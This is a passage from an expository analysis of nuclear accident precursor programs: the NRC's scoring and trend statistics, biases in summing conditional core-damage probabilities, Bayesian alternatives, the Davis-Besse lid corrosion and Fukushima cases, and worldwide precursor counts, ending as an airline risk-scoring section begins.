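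Six of the ten precursors involved emergency diesel generators or the equipment they need to run. There were 16 generator precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the highest three-year total in the program's history.

The total for 2015–2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period. It had been 138 for 2009–2018, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). Part of the drop may come from changes in what the program examined. Operators were sending in 300 to 400 reports a year in 2018, about twice as many as in 2024. The NRC also changed its screening criteria that year to set aside as many reports as it could without losing precursors. Other changes worked in the opposite direction. The program began to include earthquake risk for all degraded conditions in 2018 and high-wind risk in 2020, which can only raise their scores.

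The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. In a separate report for fiscal year 2025, the NRC said that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which include significant precursors.

### Two events and most of the risk

The two important precursors account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. Duane Arnold scored 8 in 10,000, and the other scored between 1 and 10 in 10,000. Together they add up to between 9 and 18 in 10,000, so the total for all 74 is roughly 14 to 28 in 10,000. The other 72 average about 7 to 13 in a million, so the Duane Arnold storm carried as much risk as 60 to 120 of them.

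The NRC's yearly risk index shows the average risk from precursors per plant. Unlike a simple count, it gives more weight to serious events and spreads long-lasting faults over the whole time they existed. The figures above give a rough ten-year average of between 1.5 and 3 in a million per reactor-year, based on about 95 reactors, or some 950 reactor-years. This average leaves out every event below the thresholds, including the Waterford fire, so it is not an estimate of the core damage rate.

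Trends are hard to detect because most of the risk came from two events. Without the two important precursors, the total risk would have been about a third as high, but the count would have dropped only 3%, from 74 to 72.

The index avoids this problem but depends heavily on when one or two events happen. The NRC found seven important precursors from 2010 to 2012, none from 2013 to 2019, and two from 2020 to 2024. The last two are weak evidence of an increase, because even if the rate had been constant throughout 2015–2024, there would have been a 1 in 4 chance that both would fall in the second half. It would take five such events, all in the second half, to bring that chance below 5%.

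The NRC tests for trends by calculating a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if the true rate had not changed. It reports a trend if the p-value is 0.05 or less. For 2015–2024, the p-value was 0.6 for all precursors, 0.6 for important ones and 0.7 for the index, so none met that threshold. A large change could go undetected even in the test of all 74 precursors. In a simple comparison of the first five years with the last five, the precursors would have to split at least 28 to 46, an increase of 64%, to be significant at the 5% level.

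The NRC found only one trend, a decline in precursors at boiling-water reactors, with a p-value of 0.05. But it tested nine groups of precursors, and nine independent tests at that threshold would find at least one trend 37% of the time even if no rate were changing. The 37% is approximate because the groups overlap, so the tests aren't independent.

The NRC took the lack of a rising trend as a sign that plant owners' risk management and its own oversight were working. That may well be true, but these tests would probably have shown no rising trend even if risk had risen moderately.

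### Reforms of 2025 and 2026

The rules for reporting and inspection may now be changing. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. In a letter that September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under the order. The committee also noted that the NRC had already revised its reactor oversight process and completed a reorganization, and questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect on safety.

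One of the proposals would change the rules for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear plants and reduce routine reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). That summary does not mention licensee event reports, the precursor program's main source of data, so it is unclear whether the program would lose any of them. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* gives the deadline for comments as 9 November 2026, and its title indicates that the NRC also renewed its existing event-reporting forms.

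Changes to inspections could matter as much as changes to reporting. Inspection findings provided the scores for eight of the ten precursors in 2024, and the generator failure at Waterford was counted only because of an inspection finding. If inspectors examined fewer faults, the program could still analyze those that operators reported, but it might never learn of the others, and the count could fall without any plant becoming safer.

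Another proposal, an optional rule described in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, would let owners use PRA results to show that a change to a plant does not need the NRC's advance approval. Errors in a plant's risk model could then affect which changes the NRC reviews. Precursor analyses can reveal such errors because they compare the models with real events. At Duane Arnold, for example, the analyst found that the NRC's model did not account for the crew's ability to bypass a clogged strainer, although the crew had done so.

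## Four ways of adding up the reactor precursors of 1990–1993

The simplest way to turn precursor scores into a core damage rate is to add them up and divide by the number of reactor-years. Minarick and Kukielka got the upper end of their range for 1969–1979 this way. The method has an upward bias, meaning that its answers are too high on average. By the mid-1990s, statisticians had proposed three other ways to estimate the rate from the same kind of data. Cooke and Goossens, who had also studied precursor methods for the chemical industry, proposed one, and Vicki Bier at the University of Wisconsin and Abramson each proposed another. A 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared all four methods on the precursors of 1990–1993.

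### The plain sum

Sattison gives the number of precursors in each band of scores, which is enough to put limits on the plain sum for those four years:

| CCDP | Precursors | Smallest possible total | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 0.00033 | 0.0033 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 35 | 0.000035 | 0.00035 |
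| All | 99 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |

The US had slightly more than 100 reactors, so the four years covered roughly 400 reactor-years. The plain sum therefore gives a core damage rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the scores were spread evenly within each band on a logarithmic scale, the estimate would be about 4 in 100,000.

That is about a quarter of the 1980–81 estimate, but the scoring had changed too much for a fair comparison. It changed even within the four years, because in 1992 analysts began giving plants credit for backup equipment and procedures that the basic models left out, which lowered the scores.

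### How the sum counts one danger three times

The source of the bias is easiest to see in the plant with two independent backups, where an initiating event happens once in ten years and each backup fails one time in a hundred. The true accident rate is 1 in 100,000 per year. Suppose that each backup fails because it is out of service for 1% of the year, or three to four days. An analyst who scored everything in the plant's records would get these yearly averages:

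- initiating events: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- days when the first backup is out: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- days when the second backup is out: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The sum is 3 in 100,000, three times the true rate. An accident at this plant requires an initiating event while both backups are out. Each line starts from one of these three conditions (the initiating event or one of the two backup outages) and estimates how often all three coincide, so the sum counts every accident three times.

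With three backups there would be four such lines, and the sum would be four times too high. Dividing the sum by the number of ingredients would fix this if there were only one path to an accident, but a reactor has many paths with different numbers of barriers. The same broken pump can also be part of several paths.

*An interpretation of accident precursor data*, a 1993 NRC conference paper, describes the rule that increases the excess. When a failure has happened, analysts replace its ordinary probability with the chance that the crew would not have recovered from it. In the example, an initiating event that occurs while the first backup is out of service scores 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Such an event happens only once in a thousand years, but it adds another 1 in 100,000 to the yearly sum. Accidents, scored as 1 each, add the same amount again, bringing the total to about five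 times the true rate.

### Counting each path once

One way to avoid the bias is to choose a single stage that every accident must pass through and count only the events that reach it. For the two-backup plant, over 1,000 plant-years, the choices look like this:

| Events counted | Expected number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All initiating events | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Initiating events in which the first backup fails | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
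| Accidents | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Dividing any of the totals by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. The mistake is to add the rows together.

The choice of row still matters because chance affects some rows more than others. The number of initiating events will usually be within 20% of 100. But there is a 37% chance that the first backup never fails during an initiating event, which would make the estimate zero, and a 26% chance that it fails at least twice, which would make the estimate at least double the true value.

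Errors in the model have the opposite effect. Suppose both backups fail three times as often as the analyst believes. An estimate based on all initiating events will be nine times too low, because it uses both wrong probabilities. An estimate based on failures of the first backup will be only three times too low, because the records already reflect how often that backup fails. Counting accidents requires no failure probabilities, but there are almost never any to count.

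Using only initiating events would also discard much of the program's data. All 14 precursors identified for fiscal year 2002 were degraded conditions, according to *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005). An estimate for that year based only on initiating events would have been zero, even though the year included the most recent significant precursor.

The Los Alamos comparison was meant to determine how large the bias of the plain sum is in practice. It used each of the four estimators to calculate average core damage rates for several classes of reactor. Such a comparison can show how far the estimators disagree but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rates. The paper acknowledges this, and its claims about bias are based on theory alone.

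A simulation gets around the problem because the researcher chooses the true rate, generates artificial precursors from it and checks how close each estimator comes. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators this way to find which were most suitable for practical use. Even a simulation assumes that the scores are reasonable. Correcting a three- or fivefold overcount would be worthwhile, but INPO and the program's analysts had differed by a much larger factor, about thirty, over the scores for 1969–1979.

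In *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) reviewed the program's methods and suggested alternatives. They judged the program useful but called for more care in interpreting its results.

### Learning from successes

A list of precursors records what went wrong but not how many times the same equipment worked. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, proposed a Bayesian method that uses both. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, an estimate based on earlier knowledge, and revises it as evidence comes in.

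Suppose that an analyst's prior for a pump carries as much weight as one failure in 100 starts. The pump then starts 300 more times and fails once. The revised failure probability is

(1 + 1) ÷ (100 + 300) = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The number of failures has doubled, but the estimate has halved because of the 299 successes. In the plain sum, the new failure would add a precursor, and the successes would not lower the total unless the analyst also updated the model's failure probabilities.

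The prior also keeps the estimate above zero when nothing has failed. With no failures in the 300 starts, the estimate would be 1 in 400. But the prior can dominate when there is little evidence. An analyst whose prior was worth one failure in 1,000 starts would estimate 1 in 650 from the same single failure in 300 starts. The two analysts would still differ by a factor of three after 300 starts, which is a lot of evidence for a single pump.

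Johnson and Rasmuson also showed that the sum of the conditional probabilities overestimates the accident rate. They suggested the probability of at least one core damage accident in a given period as another measure of how close the industry had come to an accident. Unlike a sum of scores, this probability can never exceed 1.

When scores are high, their sum can be well above the chance of at least one accident. Leaving out Three Mile Island, the scores of the significant events of 1969–1979 added up to 0.94. If the events were independent, the probability that none of them would have led to core damage was about 0.61 (for Browns Ferry) × 0.75 (for Rancho Seco) × 0.74 (for the rest), or 34%, so the chance of at least one accident was 66%. For 1990–1993, the two measures are almost the same, because even the largest possible sum, 0.044, corresponds to a 4.3% chance of at least one accident.

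A basic Bayesian estimate can still go wrong by treating different plants as alike, which was one of the objections to the first precursor study. A hierarchical model instead allows each source of data to have its own failure rate and estimates how much the rates vary. Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, applied one to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that the hierarchical model responded more strongly to changes in precursor data than an ordinary Bayesian model did. They considered this an advantage, but it is only an advantage if the data reflect changes in safety rather than changes in what people report.

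### Events missing from the sum

Leaving events out biases the sum downward. The program first applied its threshold of 1 in a million to the precursors of 1987, and 30 of that year's 63 fell below it. Those 30 added at most 30 in a million to the sum, while the other 33 added at least 1,104 in a million, so the threshold removed nearly half of the precursors but less than 3% of the total risk. For 1984–1986, when the program still listed low-scoring events, 53 of the 145 precursors scored below 1 in a million and together contributed at most about 0.1% of the total.

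Unscored events are a bigger problem. For 1990–1993, Sattison counts 168 events that analysts considered potentially significant but did not analyze, because analysis was impractical or they had too little information. These events outnumber the precursors. An average score of 1 in a million would have added about 1% to the plain sum of 0.017 used for the estimate of 4 in 100,000, while an average of 1 in 10,000 would have doubled the sum.

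The program also drops several kinds of routine event before scoring. According to an NRC summary of the screening process, these include equipment failures that leave the backups intact and events no worse than an uncomplicated shutdown. Each carries very little risk, but there can be many of them.

The threshold matters more now that the measured risk is lower. The precursors of 2015–2024 averaged between 1.5 and 3 in a million per reactor-year. If every reactor had one uncomplicated shutdown a year with a score just below 1 in a million, those shutdowns would add between a third and two-thirds as much risk as all the precursors. That frequency and score are illustrative, but they show how a threshold that hardly affected the total in 1987 could leave out a substantial part of it today.

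### Barriers that depend on each other

Multiplying failure probabilities as if barriers were independent also makes an estimate too low. A barrier's failure may be linked to the failure of another barrier or to the initiating event it is meant to protect against. For example, the storm at Duane Arnold cut off outside power and clogged a strainer that one of the emergency generators needed.

Suppose that one in ten initiating events at the two-backup plant is a severe storm, and that each backup fails one time in 20 during a storm instead of one in 100. Even if the backups fail independently of each other within a storm, the accident rate is

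(0.09 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.000034, or 3.4 in 100,000 per year.

An analyst who used failure probabilities from calm-weather tests would get 1 in 100,000. Counting every accident path three times as well would raise the estimate to 3 in 100,000, which is almost right, but only because two unrelated errors nearly cancel. Correcting only the overcounting would make the estimate worse.

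*On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that regulators should stop requiring core damage frequencies because the calculation cannot account for dependence between initiating events and the equipment that protects against them, which makes the result too low. Reyes reports that the core damage frequencies from the NRC's models differed from those in plant owners' PRAs by no more than 15 to 20%, but models that made the same assumption about independence could agree this closely and still both be wrong.

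Precursors can provide the missing evidence because they show which failures occur together. In *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, Bier and Yi (1995) developed one way to use this evidence. The same safety system can have different failure probabilities in normal and accident conditions, and a Bayesian analyst has to specify in advance how the two are related, which is difficult in practice. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) addresses this with a copula, a mathematical function that joins separate probability distributions into one.

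The choice can have a large effect. Suppose that a pump is either good or bad, with equal probability. A good pump fails one test in 1,000 and a bad one fails one in 100, and both are ten times as likely to fail during an accident. Before any tests, the average chance of failure in an accident is 5.5%. If the pump then passes 300 tests in a row, it is probably good, and the chance falls to 1.6%. But if performance in tests is unrelated to performance in accidents, the chance is still 5.5%. Finding out which assumption is right requires records of how pumps performed in real emergencies, or in conditions close to them, because more tests cannot settle it.

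### Why the NRC reports ranks and trends

According to Sattison, the program focused primarily on the combined risk from all operating plants over a given period, and this was still a primary objective in 2004. But the NRC did not always give high priority to estimating the overall accident rate. A 1983 NRC memo ranks three objectives by priority. The first was to identify the sequences of events most likely to lead to severe core damage. The second was to find precursors that PRAs had missed or predicted poorly. The third was to estimate failure rates and the overall frequency of core damage, as a check on PRAs.

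Sattison also describes the models introduced for the 1985 precursors as part of a shift from industry averages toward finding specific precursors and judging their significance. The reports for 1984 to 1986 accordingly sorted precursors by score instead of giving an average. Travers (1999), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, still gave identifying, documenting and ranking events as the program's primary objective. By 2005, the objectives Reyes listed included measuring trends in core damage risk and partially checking the accident sequences rated most important in PRAs. The yearly risk index is a way to measure those trends, and it can be useful for comparing years even if it does not equal the true accident rate.

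Some researchers outside the NRC have continued to estimate the rate itself. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used precursors to assess the core damage frequency of mainly Western second-generation reactors. They argue that PRAs are weakest at estimating the overall level of risk and should be supplemented with statistics from experience.

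A constant bias would not affect trends, but the program's biases have changed over time. Reyes reports a statistically significant increase from 1993 to 2004 in the lowest band of precursors, those between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The NRC attributed 20 of the precursors that contributed to this increase to the program analyzing a wider range of events. Until about 2000, for example, the program had screened out degraded conditions that mattered only in a fire, flood, earthquake or tornado.

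Another three came from the blackout that hit the northeastern United States on 14 August 2003, which produced eight precursors across all bands. A trend test that treats precursors as independent would count them as eight pieces of evidence about reactor safety, although a single grid failure caused them all.

The year a precursor is found can also be misleading. Half of the degraded-condition precursors from 1997–2004 had started before 1997, and more than half of those older faults were found at two sites, Oconee in South Carolina and D.C. Cook in Michigan. A rise in the count can therefore mean that people are finding old faults, and in that case plants may be getting safer.

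## What the reactor scores missed: Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The NRC program gave its highest score for any event after 1991 to a hole in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. The hole had been growing for years before anyone found it.

### Acid on the reactor's lid

The lid was a steel cap 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. Some of the tubes cracked, water leaked onto the lid, and the acid ate into the steel.

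*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, describes the result as a pineapple-sized cavity. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

The search that led to the hole began in spring 2001, when inspections at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, revealed tubes with cracks running around them. A tube cracked this way could break off and shoot out of the lid. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant sooner, then accepted a shutdown on 16 February.

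After the shutdown, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked tubes. Workers began repairing them by remote control from below. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, they stopped work on one tube on 6 March because the equipment was not working normally. As they removed the machine, the tube tipped over and rested against its neighbor, which would not have happened if the steel around it had been sound.

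### What people had noticed

There had been signs of trouble for almost four years:

- Before mid-1998, the plant lost no more than 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute that it could not account for. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy repaired a leaking valve in 1999, but the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
- Crews had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times.
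- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. From 1998 to 2002 the monitors clogged hundreds of times, and in 1999 the filters were also collecting rust.
- In 1998, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, FirstEnergy saw boric acid on the lid itself and blamed a leaking flange. Photographs from 2000 show rust-colored deposits there.

A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to an NRC inspector based at the plant. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a presentation to the NRC by Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein (2002), attributed the damage to inadequate inspection of the lid.

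People disagreed about how much anyone should have inferred from the signs. Corcoran lists 18 precursors at the plant, but notes that nobody could have observed two of them directly. The NRC states in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that this type of damage was unforeseen. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* also treats the connection between the signs and the damage as less obvious than the one between the warnings and the two space shuttle disasters.

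The NRC and the industry had known for about thirty years that boric acid could corrode steel, but they expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. Three engineering professors who advised GAO thought the NRC should have anticipated that some of the acid would stay wet. The rust supports their view, because it meant carbon steel was corroding somewhere in the building.

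None of these signs was likely to reach the precursor analysts, who look mainly for complicated shutdowns and failed safety systems. FirstEnergy later estimated that the tube beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for unexplained leakage. From 2000, new rules kept minor issues out of NRC inspection reports, so the reports stopped mentioning the leakage. Under the color system that began that year, the plant received only Green ratings until the hole was discovered.

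### The estimate made before the discovery

The NRC had calculated the risk of letting Davis-Besse run until February. It put the chance of a tube breaking off at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that core damage would follow at 2.7 in 1,000:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054, or about 5 in 100,000 per year.

Over seven weeks this comes to 7 in a million, but the NRC's own figure was 5 in a million. GAO's advisers thought the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion.

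The NRC staff's estimate was about right for the danger they had in mind, cracked tubes. The program's later analysis scored that danger alone at 6 in a million over six weeks. But the program scored everything wrong at the plant at 6 in 1,000 over a year. If that risk was spread evenly, the risk over seven weeks was about 8 in 10,000, or 160 times the staff's estimate.

### How the analysts reached 6 in 1,000

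The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combines the damaged lid and its cracked tubes with two other faults, which FirstEnergy identified later in 2002. All had existed together for at least a year.

The other two faults affected the equipment that cools the reactor after a leak, which the plant would have needed if the lid had burst. Emergency pumps first draw water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate the water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the reactor building. At Davis-Besse, loose paint and debris could have clogged the screen over the sump, and debris that got through could have damaged the bearings of the high-pressure pumps.

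The most likely path to core damage began with a large hole opening in the lid. The analysts gave this a chance of 2.6% over the year, compared with about 5 in a million for a large leak at a sound plant. They put the chance that the sump would clog at 20%, and the chance that the pumps would then fail to keep working at 80%. They added a 1% chance that the crew would not start recirculation:

0.026 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.01) = 0.0044.

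This path accounts for about 70% of the total. The analysts also recalculated the score with other assumptions:

| Case | Score, in a million |
|---|---|
| All faults together, best estimate | 6,000 |
| Lowest estimate for large and medium lid failures | 3,000 |
| Highest estimate for large and medium lid failures | 30,000 |
| Sump as reliable as older risk models assumed | 2,000 |
| Sump certain to clog after any leak | 30,000 |
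| High-pressure pumps sound | 5,000 |
| Damaged lid alone | 600 |
| Faulty pumps alone | 3 |
| Debris near the sump alone | 1 |

The separate scores for the lid, the pumps and the debris add up to 604 in a million, a tenth of the score for all three analyzed together. The NRC (2004) noted that its inspectors, who usually judge one fault at a time, rated the lid Red, the pumps White and the debris Yellow. On the best estimate, the hole in the lid by itself would have fallen below the threshold for a significant precursor, which is 1,000 in a million.

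The NRC's plant models had also set the sump's failure probability far too low, at 5 in 100,000. Using newer research, the analysts estimated 60% for Davis-Besse after a large pipe break, even without the extra debris. That is about 12,000 times higher, yet correcting it and the figures for smaller leaks raised the plant's estimated overall core damage rate by only about a tenth, because large leaks are normally so rare. The error mattered much more once the weakened lid made a large leak more likely.

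### How close did the lid come?

The score depends even more on how the analysts modeled the size of the hole, which the table does not cover. Engineers had measured the hole by the time of the analysis, but instead of relying only on that measurement, the analysts asked experts how large it might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown. They then simulated many possible histories, and the lid failed in about 20% of them.

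The analysis also contains a calculation for the hole as FirstEnergy found it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the lining would have burst between 2,700 and 3,300 pounds per square inch, well above the normal pressure of about 2,200. The analysts put the chance of a pressure surge bursting it within a year at about 2 in 10,000. They raised this to 2 in 1,000 to allow for uncertainty, which is still a hundredth of 20%.

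Simulating other histories is a reasonable way to judge the danger of running a reactor with an unnoticed leak, because the next hole might grow faster. But the result does not show how close this lid was to bursting. In May 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

### Three years to a score

The NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart in March 2004, published a preliminary score that September and issued the final one in March 2005, three years after the discovery. The program aimed to score events in 4 to 12 months, but Reyes noted that the first event of its kind could take longer. Davis-Besse required laboratory work on the damaged lid and new models of how it might fail. The preliminary analysis of a more familiar event, a loss of outside power at Palo Verde in Arizona in June 2004, took less than two months.

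The delay before the discovery was even longer. FirstEnergy concluded that the tube beside the hole had probably leaked for six to eight years. The weakness in the pumps dated from the plant's original design, but the program scored only the last year of these problems. Such delays were common. According to Reyes, 45% of the degraded conditions found from 1997 to 2004 had begun before fiscal year 1993.

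A precursor has no score until someone finds it, so a low total can mean either that plants are safe or that nobody has looked in the right place. The scores of the 74 precursors from 2015–2024 add up to between 14 and 28 in 10,000. Davis-Besse alone scored 60 in 10,000, so a single undiscovered fault of that size would exceed the total for all 74. The low total is fairly good evidence about equipment that plants test every month, such as diesel generators, but much weaker evidence about slow damage in places that are hard to inspect.

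### One flood at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi accident exposed a different weakness. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan cut off the plant's outside power. The three of its six reactors that were running shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami swept over the site. It was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for.

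At reactors 1 to 4 the water disabled the seawater pumps, most of the generators, and the switchgear that distributes electricity. Two air-cooled generators stood above the water in a separate building, but their switchgear was in the flooded basement, so they could not supply power. Reactors 1 and 2 lost their batteries as well. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

Risk models usually treat failures of such equipment as mostly independent, with an allowance for shared causes based on past experience. That allowance covers causes like bad fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake, but not a wave that reaches every basement on the site within minutes.

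The plant with two independent backups shows how much this can matter. Its accident rate is 1 in 100,000 per year. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood knocks out its normal supply and both backups. The accident rate becomes

0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101, or about 1 in 1,000 per year.

The risk of an accident has risen a hundredfold, and almost all of it now depends on how often the flood occurs. Years of testing the backups would not reveal the problem. The plant's own record probably wouldn't either, because the plant would have a 96% chance of running for 40 years without such a flood.

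At the neighboring Fukushima Daini plant, the difference between a near miss and an accident was small. The same earthquake and tsunami caused major flooding there, but one of the plant's four outside power lines survived. Wheatley and colleagues credit that line and outstanding work by the staff with preventing core damage.

### Earlier floods

People had seen parts of this accident before:

- In October 1991, a leaking seawater pipe flooded an emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi itself.
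- In December 1999, a storm drove water over the dikes at the Blayais plant in France. It flooded rooms at two reactors and disabled safety pumps, and some of the reactors temporarily lost outside power.
- In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India, and the operators shut down the reactor safely.
- In 2008, engineers working for Fukushima's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the site. The company asked for further study and did not raise its defenses.

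The NRC's program could not have scored any of these, because it covers only events in the United States. France and Germany have their own precursor analysts, and Wheatley and colleagues mention their work but cite no score for Blayais. The 2008 calculation was not an event, so a precursor program could not have scored it.

Even a very high score for Blayais would have measured the danger only at Blayais. For the lessons from Blayais to be useful at Fukushima, someone would have had to ask whether water could also get past Fukushima's defenses and reach redundant equipment housed in the same basements. The details of what went wrong were more useful than a score, as they were with the stuck valve in 1977.

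### Which hazards the US models include

For most of its history, the NRC's program considered a fire, flood or earthquake only if it had shut down a reactor or if a fault specifically weakened the protection against it. If a pump was broken for a month, the analyst did not usually ask what an earthquake during that time would have done.

The NRC finished adding earthquakes to every plant model in December 2017 and high winds in 2020. But according to the NRC's 2024 program description, most models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. The description does not list flooding from outside, as at Fukushima, among the hazards added to every model.

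When a hazard is missing from a model, the analyst makes a rougher judgment from other studies, some of which date from the mid-1990s. The analyst may then be able to tell whether the hazard would raise a fault above the precursor threshold, but not exactly how far above. The NRC also warns that the new parts of the models are probably less mature than the rest.

Some plant models cover much more. Wheatley and colleagues describe one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland that includes 66 initiating events for internal fires, 25 for internal floods and 26 for earthquakes, as well as a solar storm. Nobody can prove that even a list this long is complete. Wheatley and colleagues also criticize such models because only a few specialists can try to understand them fully, and the documentation for this one exceeds 10,000 pages.

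### A worldwide count

Wheatley and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tried to overcome some of these limits by pooling events from many countries. Their comparison uses 654 events from the group's database and covers about 14,900 reactor-years. They added up the scores and divided by the number of reactor-years.

The NRC had already scored US events. For events elsewhere, the researchers converted each rating on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7, into an approximate probability. Their results imply that an event rated 3, such as those at each of Daini's four reactors, counts as about a tenth of a core damage accident.

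In the table below, rates are per 10,000 reactor-years, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last column shows what the named events add.

| Region | Reactor-years | Events | Rate from other events | Added by named events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 347 | 2.5 (1.4–3.6) | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States from 1980 | 3,440 | 327 | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) | none |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 171 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | none |
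| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 82 | 1.4 (0.7–2.1) | 12.1 (Fukushima Daiichi and Daini) |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 54 | 4.8 (3.0–6.1) | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The counts partly reflect differences in reporting. The United States has about eight events per 100 reactor-years and Eastern Europe about two, although Eastern Europe has the higher estimated rate. Events with the lowest ratings, 0 and 1, make up 71% of the US total but 22% of the Eastern European one, so the Eastern European count is probably missing many minor events. Their absence has little effect on the sum, which depends mostly on serious events, but a few missing serious events would change it a great deal.

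### Comparison with risk models and real accidents

Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the US core damage rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They think the precursors support the rates from US plants' own risk models, which are below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at the best-protected sites. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the US precursor scores also come from risk models, which may leave out the same hazards. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not fully capture rare accidents beyond what a plant was designed for.

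Actual accidents provide a more independent check. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 1 to 10. The range is calculated as if the five were independent, but a single tsunami caused three of them. Counting Fukushima once gives three accidents, or 2 per 10,000.

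At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.15, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 5. The worldwide record therefore rules out 1 in 100,000, but not 1 in 10,000, as the average over the whole history of nuclear power. A modern plant on a safe site could still have a rate of 1 in 100,000, since the average includes much older and more dangerous reactors.

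Without the Fukushima events, the precursors in Japan, South Korea and India imply 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, or about a 1 in 3 chance of at least one accident in the region's 2,800 reactor-years. An accident there should not have been a great surprise, but no one could have predicted from this pooled rate that it would happen at Fukushima Daiichi or that a flood would cause it.

### Do the models learn?

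Defenders of precursor programs can reply that surprises improve the models. The NRC lists this among its program's objectives and gives examples, such as equipment failures with a shared cause and crew recovery actions missing from a model. The Davis-Besse analysis replaced a sump failure rate that had been far too low. The NRC also required more thorough inspections of reactor lids, and GAO thought another lid was unlikely to corrode severely any time soon.

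Fukushima led to changes in plants as well as models. US plant owners responded to the flood there by buying portable FLEX equipment, which reduced the danger from the 2020 windstorm at Duane Arnold in Iowa.

The reply is convincing for accidents that resemble earlier ones, provided that someone acts on the lesson. The NRC had written to plant owners about boric acid corrosion in 1988, long before the hole at Davis-Besse. The reply is less convincing for new kinds of failure. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models had not captured 30% of the US precursors from 2000 to 2010. If feedback works as its defenders claim, that share should fall over time, and the NRC could check this by publishing it every year with its count of precursors.

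## Airline incidents scored by the barriers that remained

Airlines also score events that did not end in accidents, but usually without a detailed model like the NRC's. A safety office may have hundreds or thousands of reports and has to decide quickly which to investigate. For years the usual tool was a risk matrix, a grid on which an assessor rates an event's severity on one axis and its likelihood on the other.

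In June 2007, the Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group, made up of safety specialists from airlines and other aviation organizations, began work on a replacement.

### Severity of what, likelihood of what?

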